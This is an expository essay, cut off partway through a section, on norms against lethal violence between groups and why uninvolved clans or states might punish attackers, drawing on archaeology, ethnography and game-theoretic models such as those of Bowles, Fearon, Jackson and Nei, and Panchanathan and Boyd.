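# Norms against lethal violence between groups and their enforcement by third parties

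## Norms, punishment and killing between groups

Lethal intergroup violence is the killing of members of one group by members of another who act together. It ranges from small raids to wars between states, and for most of human history no government stood above the groups to forbid it. A Bronze Age grave in Wassenaar, in the Netherlands, probably holds the victims of an early case. Amateur archaeologists who discovered the grave in 1987 found twelve men, women and children from several families, all buried at the same time about 3,400 years ago. Each skeleton bore clear marks of lethal violence. According to *Intergroup conflict*, the most likely explanation is that a neighbouring group raided their settlement.

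Suppose a third settlement, which had lost no one, lay within a day's walk. It could ignore the killing, stop trading and marrying with the raiders, or attack them. Some of its people would die in an attack, but if the attack deterred further raids, every settlement in the area would be safer, including those that had done nothing. The third settlement and all the others nearby therefore have a reason to wait for somebody else to act. A region without a government can have a working rule against killing one's neighbours only if bystanders punish attackers despite this reason to wait, and perhaps also punish bystanders who don't.

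### The basic terms

A multi-group society is a set of groups that interact repeatedly and each keep their own capacity for force. The groups could be clans living around a lake, or states.

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people expect others to enforce. For example, lake clans might agree that no clan may kill another's fishermen, and expect any clan that does to be punished. Second-party punishment comes from the victim, as when the dead fishermen's clan burns the killers' boats. Third-party punishment comes from someone the offence did not harm, such as a clan on the far shore that closes its market to the killers. A metanorm is a norm about enforcement, especially the rule that those who fail to punish deserve punishment themselves. Under such a rule, the clans would also shut out any clan that kept buying the killers' fish. A clan that kills nobody but quietly keeps buying is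 a second-order free rider, because it obeys the norm against killing but leaves punishment to others.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone in a population follows it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 in a study of animal conflict. Let E(S, T) be the payoff to an individual who plays S against one who plays T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T). The "individuals" can be clans, and a strategy can spread by imitation instead of by birth. If all the lake clans boycott killers, and a clan that skips the boycott ends up richer than the rest, others will copy it, and boycotting is not evolutionarily stable. The test is harder to interpret in a peaceful region, because clans that would punish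 killers and clans that would not earn the same until a killing occurs.

### Homicide, feud, raid, war and genocide

Anthropologists in this debate use "homicide" for a killing that grows out of a quarrel between individuals, such as two men who want the same woman. In a feud, families or clans answer one killing with another. A raid is a surprise attack by a party that strikes and withdraws, and it can be part of a feud or a war. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) defines war as organised lethal violence between social groups. Genocide aims to destroy a group as such, whatever its members have done. The distinctions between these categories are blurred, particularly in societies without a state. Basava describes how volunteers in these societies raid and ambush the places where other people live, and little separates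 combatants from everyone else.

In *Warless Societies and the Origin of War*, the anthropologist Raymond Kelly (2000) compared peaceful with warlike hunter-gatherers to work out how war began. His criterion for war, as Glowacki (2024) summarises it in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, is "social substitutability", which means that the attackers will accept any member of the other group as a target. Suppose a man from the north shore kills a man from the south shore. If the dead man's brothers take revenge on the killer's cousin, who had no part in the killing, they are treating him as a stand-in for his group rather than punishing the culprit, and a feud that works like this already follows the logic of war.

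Many evolutionary anthropologists do not use the criterion because they think a definition of war should describe behaviour, not what attackers think or what their culture permits. Glowacki defines war as any killing in which a coalition from one group attacks members of another, whatever the motive. This definition can be applied to other species because it does not require knowing whether the attackers would have accepted a different victim. By this standard, chimpanzees, wolves, meerkats and some ants have war, but no one has yet reported a killing between groups of bonobos.

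The behavioural definition seems better for counting deaths over evolutionary time, but it leaves out whether a killing was itself a punishment, which matters for enforcing a norm. A neighbour deciding whether to punish the killer needs to know this, because killing a murderer may uphold a rule against murder, while killing the murderer's cousin breaks it.

"Any member" also has exceptions in practice. By custom, the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea gave immunity to women and children, the wounded, refugees, and people from clans they were not at war with. Other societies regularly killed men, women and young children without much distinction. Basava coded 73 societies for which enemies they were likely to kill in war, and found little to no evidence that a society's size or centralisation is related to how indiscriminately it kills. The motives for extermination do seem to differ. In the small-scale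 cases that Basava reviews, attackers wiped out an enemy to forestall revenge, to take land, or because a neighbouring group was growing. Research on modern genocide repeatedly finds ideologies that exclude the victims from moral concern.

### How common killing between groups was

The most cited estimate of the share of deaths due to war comes from a 2009 paper by the economist Samuel Bowles, *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* He examined 34 archaeological and ethnographic sources, discarded those with unrepresentative or unreliable data, and kept 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates. He defined war as any event in which a coalition from one group tries to harm one or more members of another. This definition includes ambushes and revenge murders. The mean share was 14% in both sets.

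The figures vary widely around that mean. Among living or recently living peoples, they range from 4% for the Anbara of northern Australia to 30% for the Ache of Paraguay. Among archaeological sites, two neighboring burial grounds in Nubia, both 12,000 to 14,000 years old, have figures of 46% and 3%, and one site in Niger has a figure of zero.

Bowles gives reasons why such numbers could be too high or too low. Archaeologists may prefer to publish skeletons with wounds, which would raise the figure. But many violent deaths leave no trace on the skeleton, since fewer than a third of the arrows that US Army surgeons treated in the Indian Wars had struck bone. A skeleton also doesn't always show whether the killer came from outside the group. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* suggests, on grounds of plausibility alone, that other groups probably inflicted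 most lethal injuries, because killing its own members would have badly harmed a small community.

Bowles wanted the figure for a model of how altruism could evolve. In the model a group fights a decisive contest with probability k in each generation, and the losing group disappears. A behaviour that costs its bearer offspring but helps the group to win can spread if its cost stays below

c* = 2kλ [F/(1 − F) + 1/n],

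where λ is the effect of the share of altruists on the chance of winning, F measures how far groups differ genetically, and n is the number of people in one generation of the group. Groups lose half their contests on average, so k is twice the share of deaths due to war. For the Tiwi of northern Australia that share is 10%, and with λ = 2, F = 0.04 and n = 26 the formula gives c* of about 0.064. A cost of 0.03 is already heavy: without competition between groups it would cut altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations. The weak point is λ, which, as Bowles admits, nobody can measure for hunter-gatherers.

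In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg present a much more peaceful picture. They took 21 societies of nomadic hunter-gatherers from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list anthropologists use to avoid picking convenient cases. They recorded all 148 lethal events that the earliest good ethnographies describe.

| Reason for the killing | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All 21 |
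|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| Feud between families | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Dispute between groups | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Execution (of a group member or an outsider) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Accident or starvation | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 69 | 79 | 148 |

In 55% of the events with clear information, one person killed one other person. Ten of the 21 societies had no event with more than one killer, and three had no lethal events at all. Only two killings were over borders or resources. The Tiwi account for 38 of the 50 killings between groups. In the remaining societies, such killings make up about 15% of the total. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of these deaths were homicides, a few belonged to feuds, and a minority to war. They had expected this because nomadic bands are small, have no leaders who can order people to fight, own little worth stealing, have relatives in neighbouring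 bands, and can usually end a quarrel by moving away.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Bowles estimates the share of all deaths that war caused, while Fry and Söderberg count violent events and calculate what share were warlike. A society can have many more murders than war deaths and still lose a tenth of its people to war. As a result, the Tiwi are the violent exception in Fry and Söderberg's study but below average in Bowles's.

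Definitions account for more of the disagreement. Fry and Söderberg classify 17 killings in revenge against a particular killer as interpersonal events, and another 17, all Tiwi, as revenge between clans. This is close to the distinction Kelly draws. Bowles (2013) objects in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that motives make no difference to natural selection. If several members of one group cooperate to kill a member of another, he counts the event as a killing between groups, just as a killing between urban gangs is one even when it began with a personal grudge.

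The choice of societies is harder to settle. Bowles points out that the sample leaves out settled hunter-gatherers, who lived on rich coasts and rivers and often fought, and that all 21 societies were at least formally under the authority of states, which put down fighting among their subjects. He also found that the data omit four people killed by the Jarawa of the Andaman Islands in attacks on other tribes between 1872 and 1902. Glowacki adds a more damaging criticism, that where an ethnographer described war but gave no number of dead, the method in effect recorded zero. The source for the Slave, a people of northern Canada, is 33 pages long, discusses past wars, and states that nothing is known of life before contact with Europeans. The data nevertheless list the Slave as having no war. Including thirteen further cases that many scholars would count as killings between groups would raise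 the share of such killings in the whole sample from 34% to 43%.

Fry and Söderberg objected that Bowles counted massacres of indigenous people by settlers and ranchers as war deaths. Bowles replied that only two of his 23 estimates include deaths in conflicts with outsiders who were not hunter-gatherers, and that without them the overall mean falls from 14% to 13%.

On balance, the evidence is against the claim that nomadic foragers generally lacked war. Glowacki cites a 1978 survey in which 90% of forager societies had war more often than "rarely or never". But the 14% figure is an average over 23 cases that happened to leave usable evidence, so it is not a reliable estimate of the death rate across prehistory. The variation between societies is more informative than the average about the prospects for a norm against such killing. Societies with similar tools had very different rates of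 killing, and some groups of neighbouring societies, which anthropologists call peace systems, did not make war on one another.

### Why the norm is harder to enforce between groups

Within a group, people can enforce a norm without police. When a Turkana herder in East Africa deserts a raiding party, men of his age-group may tie him to a tree and beat him. Most of the conditions that make this enforcement work are missing between groups.

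One is numbers. In a band of thirty adults, twenty-eight can share the work of disciplining a man who has attacked another. Among five clans, a raid leaves only three outside the quarrel, and if one of them holds back, a third of the available force is gone. (Small numbers do have one advantage, since three clans can easily see which of them stayed at home.)

Punishing a clan is also more dangerous than punishing a man whose whole band has turned against him. The man can hardly resist, but a clan can fight back and may kill some of the punishers. Its members will see the expedition as another raid. The punishment will probably fall on people who took no part in the offence, because a few young men can start a raid without asking anyone and expose the whole clan to retaliation. And if Bowles is right that the willingness to take risks for others evolved partly through fighting between groups,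 it may well not extend to outsiders. Bystanders would then care less about deaths in another clan than about deaths in their own.

Finally, clans around a lake have no common police. Khan (2026), in *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins*, compares promises that rest on reputation alone with promises that third parties enforce. Shunning a cheat takes little effort but is a mild punishment. Third parties can add fines, imprisonment or force, and they spare the victim the burden of punishing, so their backing makes a promise easier to believe. In Khan's account, the arrangement is most complete where punishment is organised, everyone knows that it will follow, and a publicly funded body carries it out. Without such a body, each uninvolved clan has to decide for itself after a raid whether to act, supply its own men and goods, and guess what the others will do.

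## When attacking pays and how much force deters it

The number of uninvolved clans that would have to act against raiders to deter them depends on how much the raid is worth to the raiders. Ethnographic accounts suggest that raiding is usually worthwhile for the raiders, because they run little risk and keep much of the gain, while the rest of their clan suffers much of the harm.

### Raids and the imbalance of power

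According to the imbalance-of-power account of raiding, a group attacks its neighbours when the odds are heavily in its favour, because killing then carries little risk for the attackers. Chimpanzee raiding parties have about seven attackers to each victim, and the attackers are rarely seriously hurt. *The Evolution of Peace* (Glowacki 2022) describes human raiders who get similar odds through surprise, by ambushing one or two people who are fetching water or leaving the village in the morning. Raiders seldom die, and those who do have usually run into an ambush on the way. Waorani raiders in the Ecuadorian Amazon felt fear before an attack, although nobody could remember a raider being killed or badly hurt by the victims.

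In *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik, 2017), a group attacks when war is profitable for each man who joins and the attackers' combined fighting ability exceeds the defenders'. A man is more likely to join the more he expects to gain relative to what he already has. In the model, more equal groups tend to beat less equal ones, even when the less equal group is stronger, presumably because more men in the more equal group stand to gain from a victory. The model assumes that attackers suffer no casualties, so it probably overstates how often war would be profitable.

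The odds are much worse in an open attack on a group that is ready for it. *Intergroup conflict* reports that among social vertebrates, defenders are strong enough to avoid defeat in most contests. Rusch (2023), in *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict*, adds that people fight considerably harder when they are defending themselves, or think they are. An ambush avoids both advantages by catching people away from their group, so a clan that is too strong to conquer can still lose members to raids every year. Making the clan stronger will not necessarily prevent these losses, but punishing the raiders afterwards might.

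### Private gains and shared costs

Successful raiders can gain status, loot and captives. In the few societies where researchers have measured the benefits, warriors seem to have been more likely to marry and have children, though the Waorani may be an exception. Even where most people disapprove of raiding, a young man's friends may admire him for it.

The costs of a raid also fall on people who took no part in it. The victims' relatives rarely know who attacked, so their revenge is hardly more likely to kill a raider than a cousin who stayed at home. Trade and marriage with the other group become harder, and people abandon good land near the border. During Glowacki's fieldwork in East Africa, a neighbouring settlement left its sorghum to spoil shortly before the harvest because it feared a large raid by the Turkana. Raiders know that their own people may object. Where Glowacki worked,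 they hid their plans from anyone who might stop them and kept the party small so that each man's share would be larger.

Lopez (2017) argues in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* that a successful defence protects every member of the group, including those who did nothing, while the spoils of an attack go mostly to those who took part. He therefore expects people to join an attack for personal gain and a defence for the good of the group. In two survey experiments, people's willingness to fight depended strongly on whether the scenario described an attack or a defence. Answers about imaginary wars are weak evidence of what raiders do, but these answers fit the ethnography.

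### Fighting at a loss for one's group

Some people may fight even when fighting leaves them worse off. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates how such behaviour could have evolved. Each person in the simulation inherits one trait that makes him altruistic or not, and another that makes him hostile to outsiders or tolerant of them. Altruists benefit their group at a loss to themselves. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile, whom the paper calls parochial altruists, will fight.

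The simulation has 20 groups, each with 26 people of one generation. Everyone starts out tolerant and non-altruistic, according to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, a technical note to the study. Each generation then goes through the following steps.

1. Groups meet in pairs. The meeting is hostile with probability 1 − T₁T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups. If both shares are 80%, the probability is 36%. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant people gain from one another and hostile people gain nothing.
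2. A hostile meeting turns into war with probability Δ, the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. Suppose that half of one group and 30% of the other are fighters. Then Δ is 0.2 and the chance of war is 20%. The group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½Δ, here 60%, and otherwise the war is a draw.
3. On average, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If one side loses, a fraction 2.5Δ of its survivors die too, which is half of them in this case. Children of the winners take the places of the dead.
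4. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. He gets back less than 0.001 of it himself.
5. People have children in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations, and a quarter of each group moves to another group at random.

Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. The population can switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders does well alone. Altruists who never fight lose out to the free riders in their own group, and hostile people who won't take risks for their group lose the benefits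 of peaceful contact and gain nothing in return. Together the traits can spread because groups with many fighters replace groups with few.

The warlike state does not depend on extreme violence. War kills 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of the share estimated from archaeology and ethnography. Wars are most frequent when between 40% and 70% of the population are parochial altruists, because groups then differ most in strength. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are more evenly matched and fight less often.

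Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found the genes they assume. They claim only that a warlike predisposition, if there is one, could have evolved in this way. The result weakens with larger groups and more migration, both of which make groups more alike. Groups in the simulation meet only in pairs, so it doesn't test whether punishment of attackers by third groups would have kept the population peaceful.

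Deterring raiders who fight for loot requires a different threat from deterring parochial altruists, who sacrifice themselves for their group. A penalty deters a raider if he would personally lose more from it than he would gain in loot. A parochial altruist already expects to lose by fighting, so a threat to him alone may achieve little, and the penalty has to make the attack bad for his group.

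### Why nearly everyone has to refrain

Suppose clan A can raid clan B, in which case A gains 3 and B loses 5, and B can do the same to A. If each raids the other, both end up with 3 − 5 = −2. If neither raids, both end up with 0. Raiding adds 3 to a clan's total whatever its neighbour does, so both have a reason to raid, although both would be better off if neither raided than if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

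Glowacki uses the same game but argues that in societies without central leadership the players are individuals. Since even one man can draw his whole clan into a war, peace requires nearly every member of both clans to hold back, year after year. If two clans each have 100 men of fighting age, and each man independently has a 1% chance of starting a raid in a given year, the chance of a year without a raid is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A clan may also mistake an accidental death for an attack and retaliate. Peace therefore has to survive some violations, and Glowacki argues that this requires shared norms and ways of settling quarrels.

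The prisoner's dilemma may not always be the right model. Glowacki mentions the stag hunt as an alternative, in which each side does best by keeping the peace if the other does too. Two clans in a stag hunt need only trust each other enough to stay at home. In a prisoner's dilemma, a clan that is certain its neighbour will stay peaceful still gains 3 by raiding it, so peace requires a change in the payoffs.

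### Why groups fight when they could bargain

The raid also destroys value, since B loses 5 and A gains only 3. If B paid A 4 to stay at home, both would be better off than after a raid. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. Because fighting is costly, there should be an agreement that both sides prefer to it, and the puzzle is why they don't find it.

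In Fearon's model, two states dispute something they can divide, with a total value of 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. If they dislike risk, the range of acceptable splits is wider.

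Fearon considers three reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One is that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has an incentive to exaggerate them to get a better deal. If both states are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could avoid this mistake by sharing what they know, but neither can trust the other to tell the truth.

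Another reason is that they may be unable to commit to an agreement. Clan B can pay 4 to Clan A this year, but nothing stops A from raiding anyway or demanding more next year.

Fearon finds the remaining reason, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne, for example, and the dispute over it led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Rivals for a throne could agree to draw lots, for instance, but they would still need a way to make the loser accept the result.

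These reasons explain how a war can happen but don't predict when one will. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

Punishment by third parties makes starting a war less worthwhile. In the $100 example, if other states were certain to take $30 from whichever side started a war, that side would gain nothing by fighting and could no longer extract concessions by threatening to. But Fearon thinks one side may know more than the other about such things as the intentions of other states. A side that underestimates their response will attack anyway, and both it and the states that punish it will then suffer losses because the threat failed to deter it.

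### Five groups and one raid

Clans A and B now live among three uninvolved clans, C, D and E. If A raids B, A gains 3 and B loses 5. Each uninvolved clan can then give up 1 to make A lose 2. The example leaves out revenge by B to isolate what bystanders can do.

If k clans punish, A's net result is 3 − 2k. Attacking pays when one clan punishes and stops paying when two do. More generally, if a raid gains g and each punisher takes away d, deterrence requires

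kd > g.

| Uninvolved clans that punish | A's net result if each takes away 2 | A's net result if each takes away 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |

Punishment deters A only if A expects it before attacking. Suppose each of the three clans will punish with probability q. A's expected loss is 3 × 2 × q = 6q, which exceeds its gain of 3 only if q is above one half. Two clans that are certain to punish would deter A, because it would lose 4, but three clans that each punish half the time would inflict an expected loss of only 3, which equals the gain. Two punishers lose 2 between them, less than half of what B loses in a raid, and they lose nothing if the threat alone deters A. This doesn't establish whether any clan would accept a loss of 1 for B's sake.

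The last column of the table describes a stronger attacker, where A has better weapons or a fortified village and can halve each penalty. Even if all three bystanders (C, D and E) act, A breaks even, so the raid is worth trying if A has any doubt that one of them will act. A's strength may also reduce the number who act, since Rusch reports that across many models of conflict, the stronger the opponent, the less effort it is worth putting into fighting him.

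An attacker of ordinary strength can use bribes instead. If A persuades D and E to stay out, only C punishes, and A has 3 − 2 = 1 left to share. It could give D and E 0.25 each and keep 0.5. These small bribes can be enough because D and E would also each lose 1 by punishing. If C takes a bribe too, A has the full 3 to share, and only B is worse off. Such bribes were common in European diplomacy. Fearon quotes the historian Paul Schroeder's judgement that patronage and bribery were a major element of eighteenth-century international relations.

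The example treats the clan as a single player, which leaves out a further difficulty that follows from Glowacki's account. Suppose the raiders make up a tenth of clan A, keep the whole gain of 3, and suffer only a tenth of any penalty on the clan. If all three bystanders punish, the clan loses 6, but the raiders lose only 0.6 of that and still come out 2.4 ahead. Raiding remains worthwhile for them unless the punishers can single them out or their own clan stops them.

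### Alliances, trade and war between states

States try to solve the problem by promising in advance to defend one another. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, ask whether any pattern of such promises could keep the peace. In their model, countries are points in a network and alliances are the links between them. A country can attack together with any of its allies, and the target's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if

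M(C) > γM(C′),

where M(C) is the attackers' combined military strength, M(C′) is the defenders', and γ is above 1 when defence has the advantage. A country is vulnerable if some possible group of attackers could defeat it.

Jackson and Nei call a network of alliances war-stable if it meets three conditions: no country is vulnerable, no two countries could make any country vulnerable by forming a new alliance, and any country that dropped an alliance would become vulnerable. The last condition reflects the assumption that maintaining alliances takes resources.

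They prove that with three or more countries, no network that contains any alliances is war-stable, whatever the countries' strengths. A ring of five countries, each allied with its two neighbours, illustrates why. Country 1 is allied with 2 and 5, every country has a strength of 1, and defenders count double (γ = 2). The strongest attack country 1 can face is from 2, 3 and 4, with a strength of 3. Country 5 helps defend it, so the defence counts as 2 × 2 = 4 and holds. But if 3 and 5 form an alliance, country 3 can attack with 2, 4 and 5. Country 1 then has a defence of only 2 against a strength of 4, because both its allies have joined the attack.

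Country 1 would be safe from this only if it could hold out alone against all four others. But then it would need no allies and would drop them. The one exception to the theorem is a world with no alliances at all, which is stable if the weakest country can withstand the two strongest together. (The result does depend on who may join an attack. If all the attackers must be allied with one another, some large networks are stable when attack has the advantage.)

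In the ring, countries 2 and 5 act much like the bribed clans. They should defend country 1, but a share of the spoils is enough to turn them against it.

Trade changes the result in two ways. It gives countries a reason to keep alliances that they don't need for defence, so each country has more potential defenders. It also makes conquest less attractive to the victim's trading partners, who would lose a customer. Suppose that all countries are alike and that each does best with d partners. If the spoils of conquering a country are at most twice what an attacker would lose by losing one partner, then any network in which every country has d partners is stable, provided that

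γ ≥ (d + 1)/(d − 1).

If each country has ten partners, defenders need an advantage of only 11/9, or about 1.22. When the spoils are larger than this, peace is still possible, but only if countries have few allies in common and defence has a greater advantage.

The historical trends broadly fit the model. The average number of wars per year for each pair of countries fell from 0.00056 between 1820 and 1959 to 0.00005 between 1960 and 2000. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. An alliance had about a 70% chance of lasting another five years in the earlier period and a 95% chance in the later one.

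The volume of trade fits the timing of the fall in wars poorly. World exports were 11.9% of GDP in 1913, just before the First World War, and only 7.1% in 1950. They did not return to their 1913 level until the 1970s, yet the fall in wars is just as steep if one divides the period at 1950. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* explains that the researchers therefore looked at the number of trading partners per country, which rose from about three in 1870 to between 17 and 34, depending on the definition.

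Jackson and Nei's statistical tests are less conclusive than the trends. Among countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other between 1950 and 2000, pairs that traded more were much less likely to be at war. But war interrupts trade, so they also look at only the first year of each war. The estimated effect then shrinks by about two-thirds, and it is no longer statistically significant once they allow for repeated observations of the same pair. A country's trade with its allies is also associated with fewer wars, but this association disappears when Jackson and Nei control for fixed differences between countries.

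Other research they cite has mixed results. One study of Europe between 1870 and 1938 found that very close economic ties could accompany more conflict. Another, covering 1950 to 2000, found that two countries were less likely to clash if they traded more with each other, but more likely to if one of them traded more with the rest of the world.

The same decades also brought nuclear weapons, higher incomes, more democracies and a legal ban on conquest. Jackson and Nei argue that nuclear weapons alone can't explain the pattern, because their theorem holds for any distribution of military strength. If every country had nuclear weapons, the model would predict peace without alliances, yet many countries have alliances. This argument assumes that countries abandon alliances they don't need, but governments also keep them out of habit or shared ideology, or as insurance against dangers they can't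 foresee.

A more basic objection is that states are not single players with one set of interests. Glowacki thinks the assumption suits states better than clans, because a chain of command can stop soldiers from starting wars on their own. But he notes that an authoritarian leader, such as Vladimir Putin, can start a war without asking anyone. Fearon leaves out cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while their citizens bear the burden, though he considers them very important in practice. Rusch calls it unrealistic to treat groups as single actors, and describes how elites who want a war can use rewards or coercion to get others to fight it. A loss of trade that would deter a country as a whole may not deter a ruler whose own income and position are safe.

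The alliance model also leaves out Fearon's main reasons for war. Everyone in it knows who would win, so nobody attacks by mistake. Most importantly, Jackson and Nei assume that allies who could successfully defend a country will do so, even though each defender in the five-clan example loses 1 by defending and would prefer to leave the defense to the others.

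## Why an uninvolved group would punish an attacker

After A raids B, clan C can give up 1 to make A lose 2, but C gains nothing immediately. C will punish only if doing so improves its position later, or if its people punish out of habit or principle. Most models of this behaviour describe individuals in large populations, and some no longer apply when the players are five clans.

### Repeated dealings

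A clan that expects to live beside the same neighbours for years has to weigh the gain from a raid against what will follow. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's gains and losses compared with this year's. The weight is low if the clan is impatient or may soon move away. Suppose A and B can raid each other every year, and that after one raid neither ever trusts the other again. If A attacks first, it gains 3 in that year and then loses 2 in every later year, because each clan now raids the other. A does better by keeping the peace if

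2δ/(1 − δ) > 3,

which requires δ to be above 0.6.

This threat works only if A and B keep meeting. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the theory to people who change partners over time. They cooperate because anyone who cheats one partner will face sanctions from others.

Kandori shows that this can work even when people know only what has happened to them. A person whose partner cheats him starts to cheat his later partners, they do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the original cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate these "contagion strategies" with large groups, where people know little about one another's past. In small groups, people can see who misbehaved and exclude or punish him.

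Contagion is a poor way to prevent killing. Suppose there are five clans, and B answers A's raid by raiding C, which then raids D. A single attack would start a general war. The threat of that war might deter A, but one accidental death could also start it. The clans have a better way to prevent killing if they can find out who attacked.

In Kandori's more general result, everyone carries a public label that changes with his conduct according to a fixed rule, and others treat him as his label prescribes. A community can then sustain any outcome that benefits all its members, provided they care enough about the future. This works well with few players, because five clans can keep track of one another's labels more easily than the inhabitants of a city can. But the result shows only that peace is one of many possible outcomes. Also, the sanction in a prisoner's dilemma is to stop cooperating,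 which benefits the punisher immediately. A bystander who has to give up 1 to punish needs a further reason.

### Losing protection

One such reason is standing, a public record of a clan's good or bad conduct that determines whether others will protect it or may harm it without penalty. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models standing in a large population randomly divided into groups of n people. Each person first decides whether to give up C for something that benefits the rest of the group. Many rounds of mutual aid follow. In each round, one randomly chosen member is in need, and every other member can give up c to provide him with b. Another round follows with probability w.

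Defectors never contribute or help. Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone. Shunners contribute too, but they refuse to help people in bad standing. Anyone who did not contribute is in bad standing for life, and anyone who fails to help a person in good standing loses his own standing until he next helps someone. Cooperators and Shunners sometimes fail to help by mistake, with probability e. Once Shunners are common, Defectors cannot spread if

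[(n − 1)/n] × [(1 − e)/(1 − w)] × (b − c)(1 − we) > C.

The left side is what a person gains from mutual aid over a lifetime. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, groups have 100 members, mutual aid lasts 20 rounds on average, giving help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, and 5% of attempts to help fail. The left side is then about 17.9, far above the contribution of 5. With groups of five it would still be 14.5, so small group size weakens the incentive to contribute only a little.

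Cooperators are the second-order free riders in this model, but they do worse than Shunners. When a Shunner refuses to help someone in bad standing, he avoids losing c, while a Cooperator helps and loses it. Mistakes favour Shunners in this model because they create more people whom a Shunner can refuse to help. Mistakes usually undermine punishment, because punishers lose something each time they punish another offence.

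A clan that refuses to give raiders grain during a famine is acting like a Shunner, but one that sends men to attack the raiders is not, because it loses something by doing so. In the five-clan example, a clan still loses 1 by punishing, so standing has to work by increasing what a clan loses if it stays at home.

Suppose a bystander that fails to punish A loses its protection for one year, so any clan may raid it without penalty. If the chance of a raid is 0.8, the bystander expects to lose 0.8 × 5 = 4. C loses 1 now by punishing A but avoids that expected loss next year, so punishing is worthwhile if 4δ > 1, or δ > ¼.

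The calculation assumes that every clan knows, and agrees on, which bystanders punished. It also assumes that clans that punished are safe from raids the following year, that shirkers regain their standing after that year, and that a clan that raids a shirker keeps its own good standing. The result also depends on how dangerous it is to be unprotected and how much a clan loses by punishing.

| Chance that someone raids an unprotected clan | Expected loss | δ must exceed, if punishing costs 1 | δ must exceed, if punishing costs 2 |
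|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | punishing never pays | punishing never pays |

The threat to punish shirkers is more credible than a promise to punish raiders, because whoever carries it out gains 3 instead of losing 1. But that gain is also a problem, because a rule meant to prevent killing now lets clans profit from killing people whose only offence was to stay at home. Clans could withdraw trade or famine relief instead, but a milder penalty would deter less.

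Standing makes it harder for A to bribe the bystanders. Bribes of 0.25 were enough for D and E when staying at home carried no penalty. Now a clan that stays at home saves 1 but expects to lose 4δ, so it will want a bribe of more than 4δ − 1. If δ is 0.5, that is more than 1. Bribing all three bystanders would then cost A more than its gain of 3. Bribing only D and E would cost more than 2, but A's gain after C's punishment would be only 1.

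Exclusion is vulnerable to collusion when there are few clans. A person whom 99 others shun has no one left to ask for help. But if D and E both stay at home, they can ignore each other's bad standing and defend each other. Together with A, they make up three of the five clans, so it is unclear which side is being excluded. The 0.8 chance in the example assumes that D and E do not collude.

Panchanathan and Boyd's model also does not explain how the rule originates. In a population of Reciprocators, people practise mutual aid regardless of who contributed at the start. If a few Shunners appear, they refuse to help non-contributors. The Reciprocators see nothing wrong with non-contributors, so they treat the refusal as an offence and stop helping the Shunners. The new rule therefore cannot spread while Shunners are rare, even if they are somewhat more likely than chance to end up in the same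 groups. Five clans could avoid this problem because their leaders could meet and adopt the rule all at once.

### Preventing the next raid on oneself

C might also punish A for fear of being the next victim. Suppose that A will raid one of the other four clans at random next year unless enough bystanders punish it now. C then has a one-in-four chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 1.25. If D is ready to punish and two punishers are enough to stop A, C's choice determines whether A is stopped. Giving up 1 to punish A is then worthwhile for C if δ is above 0.8.

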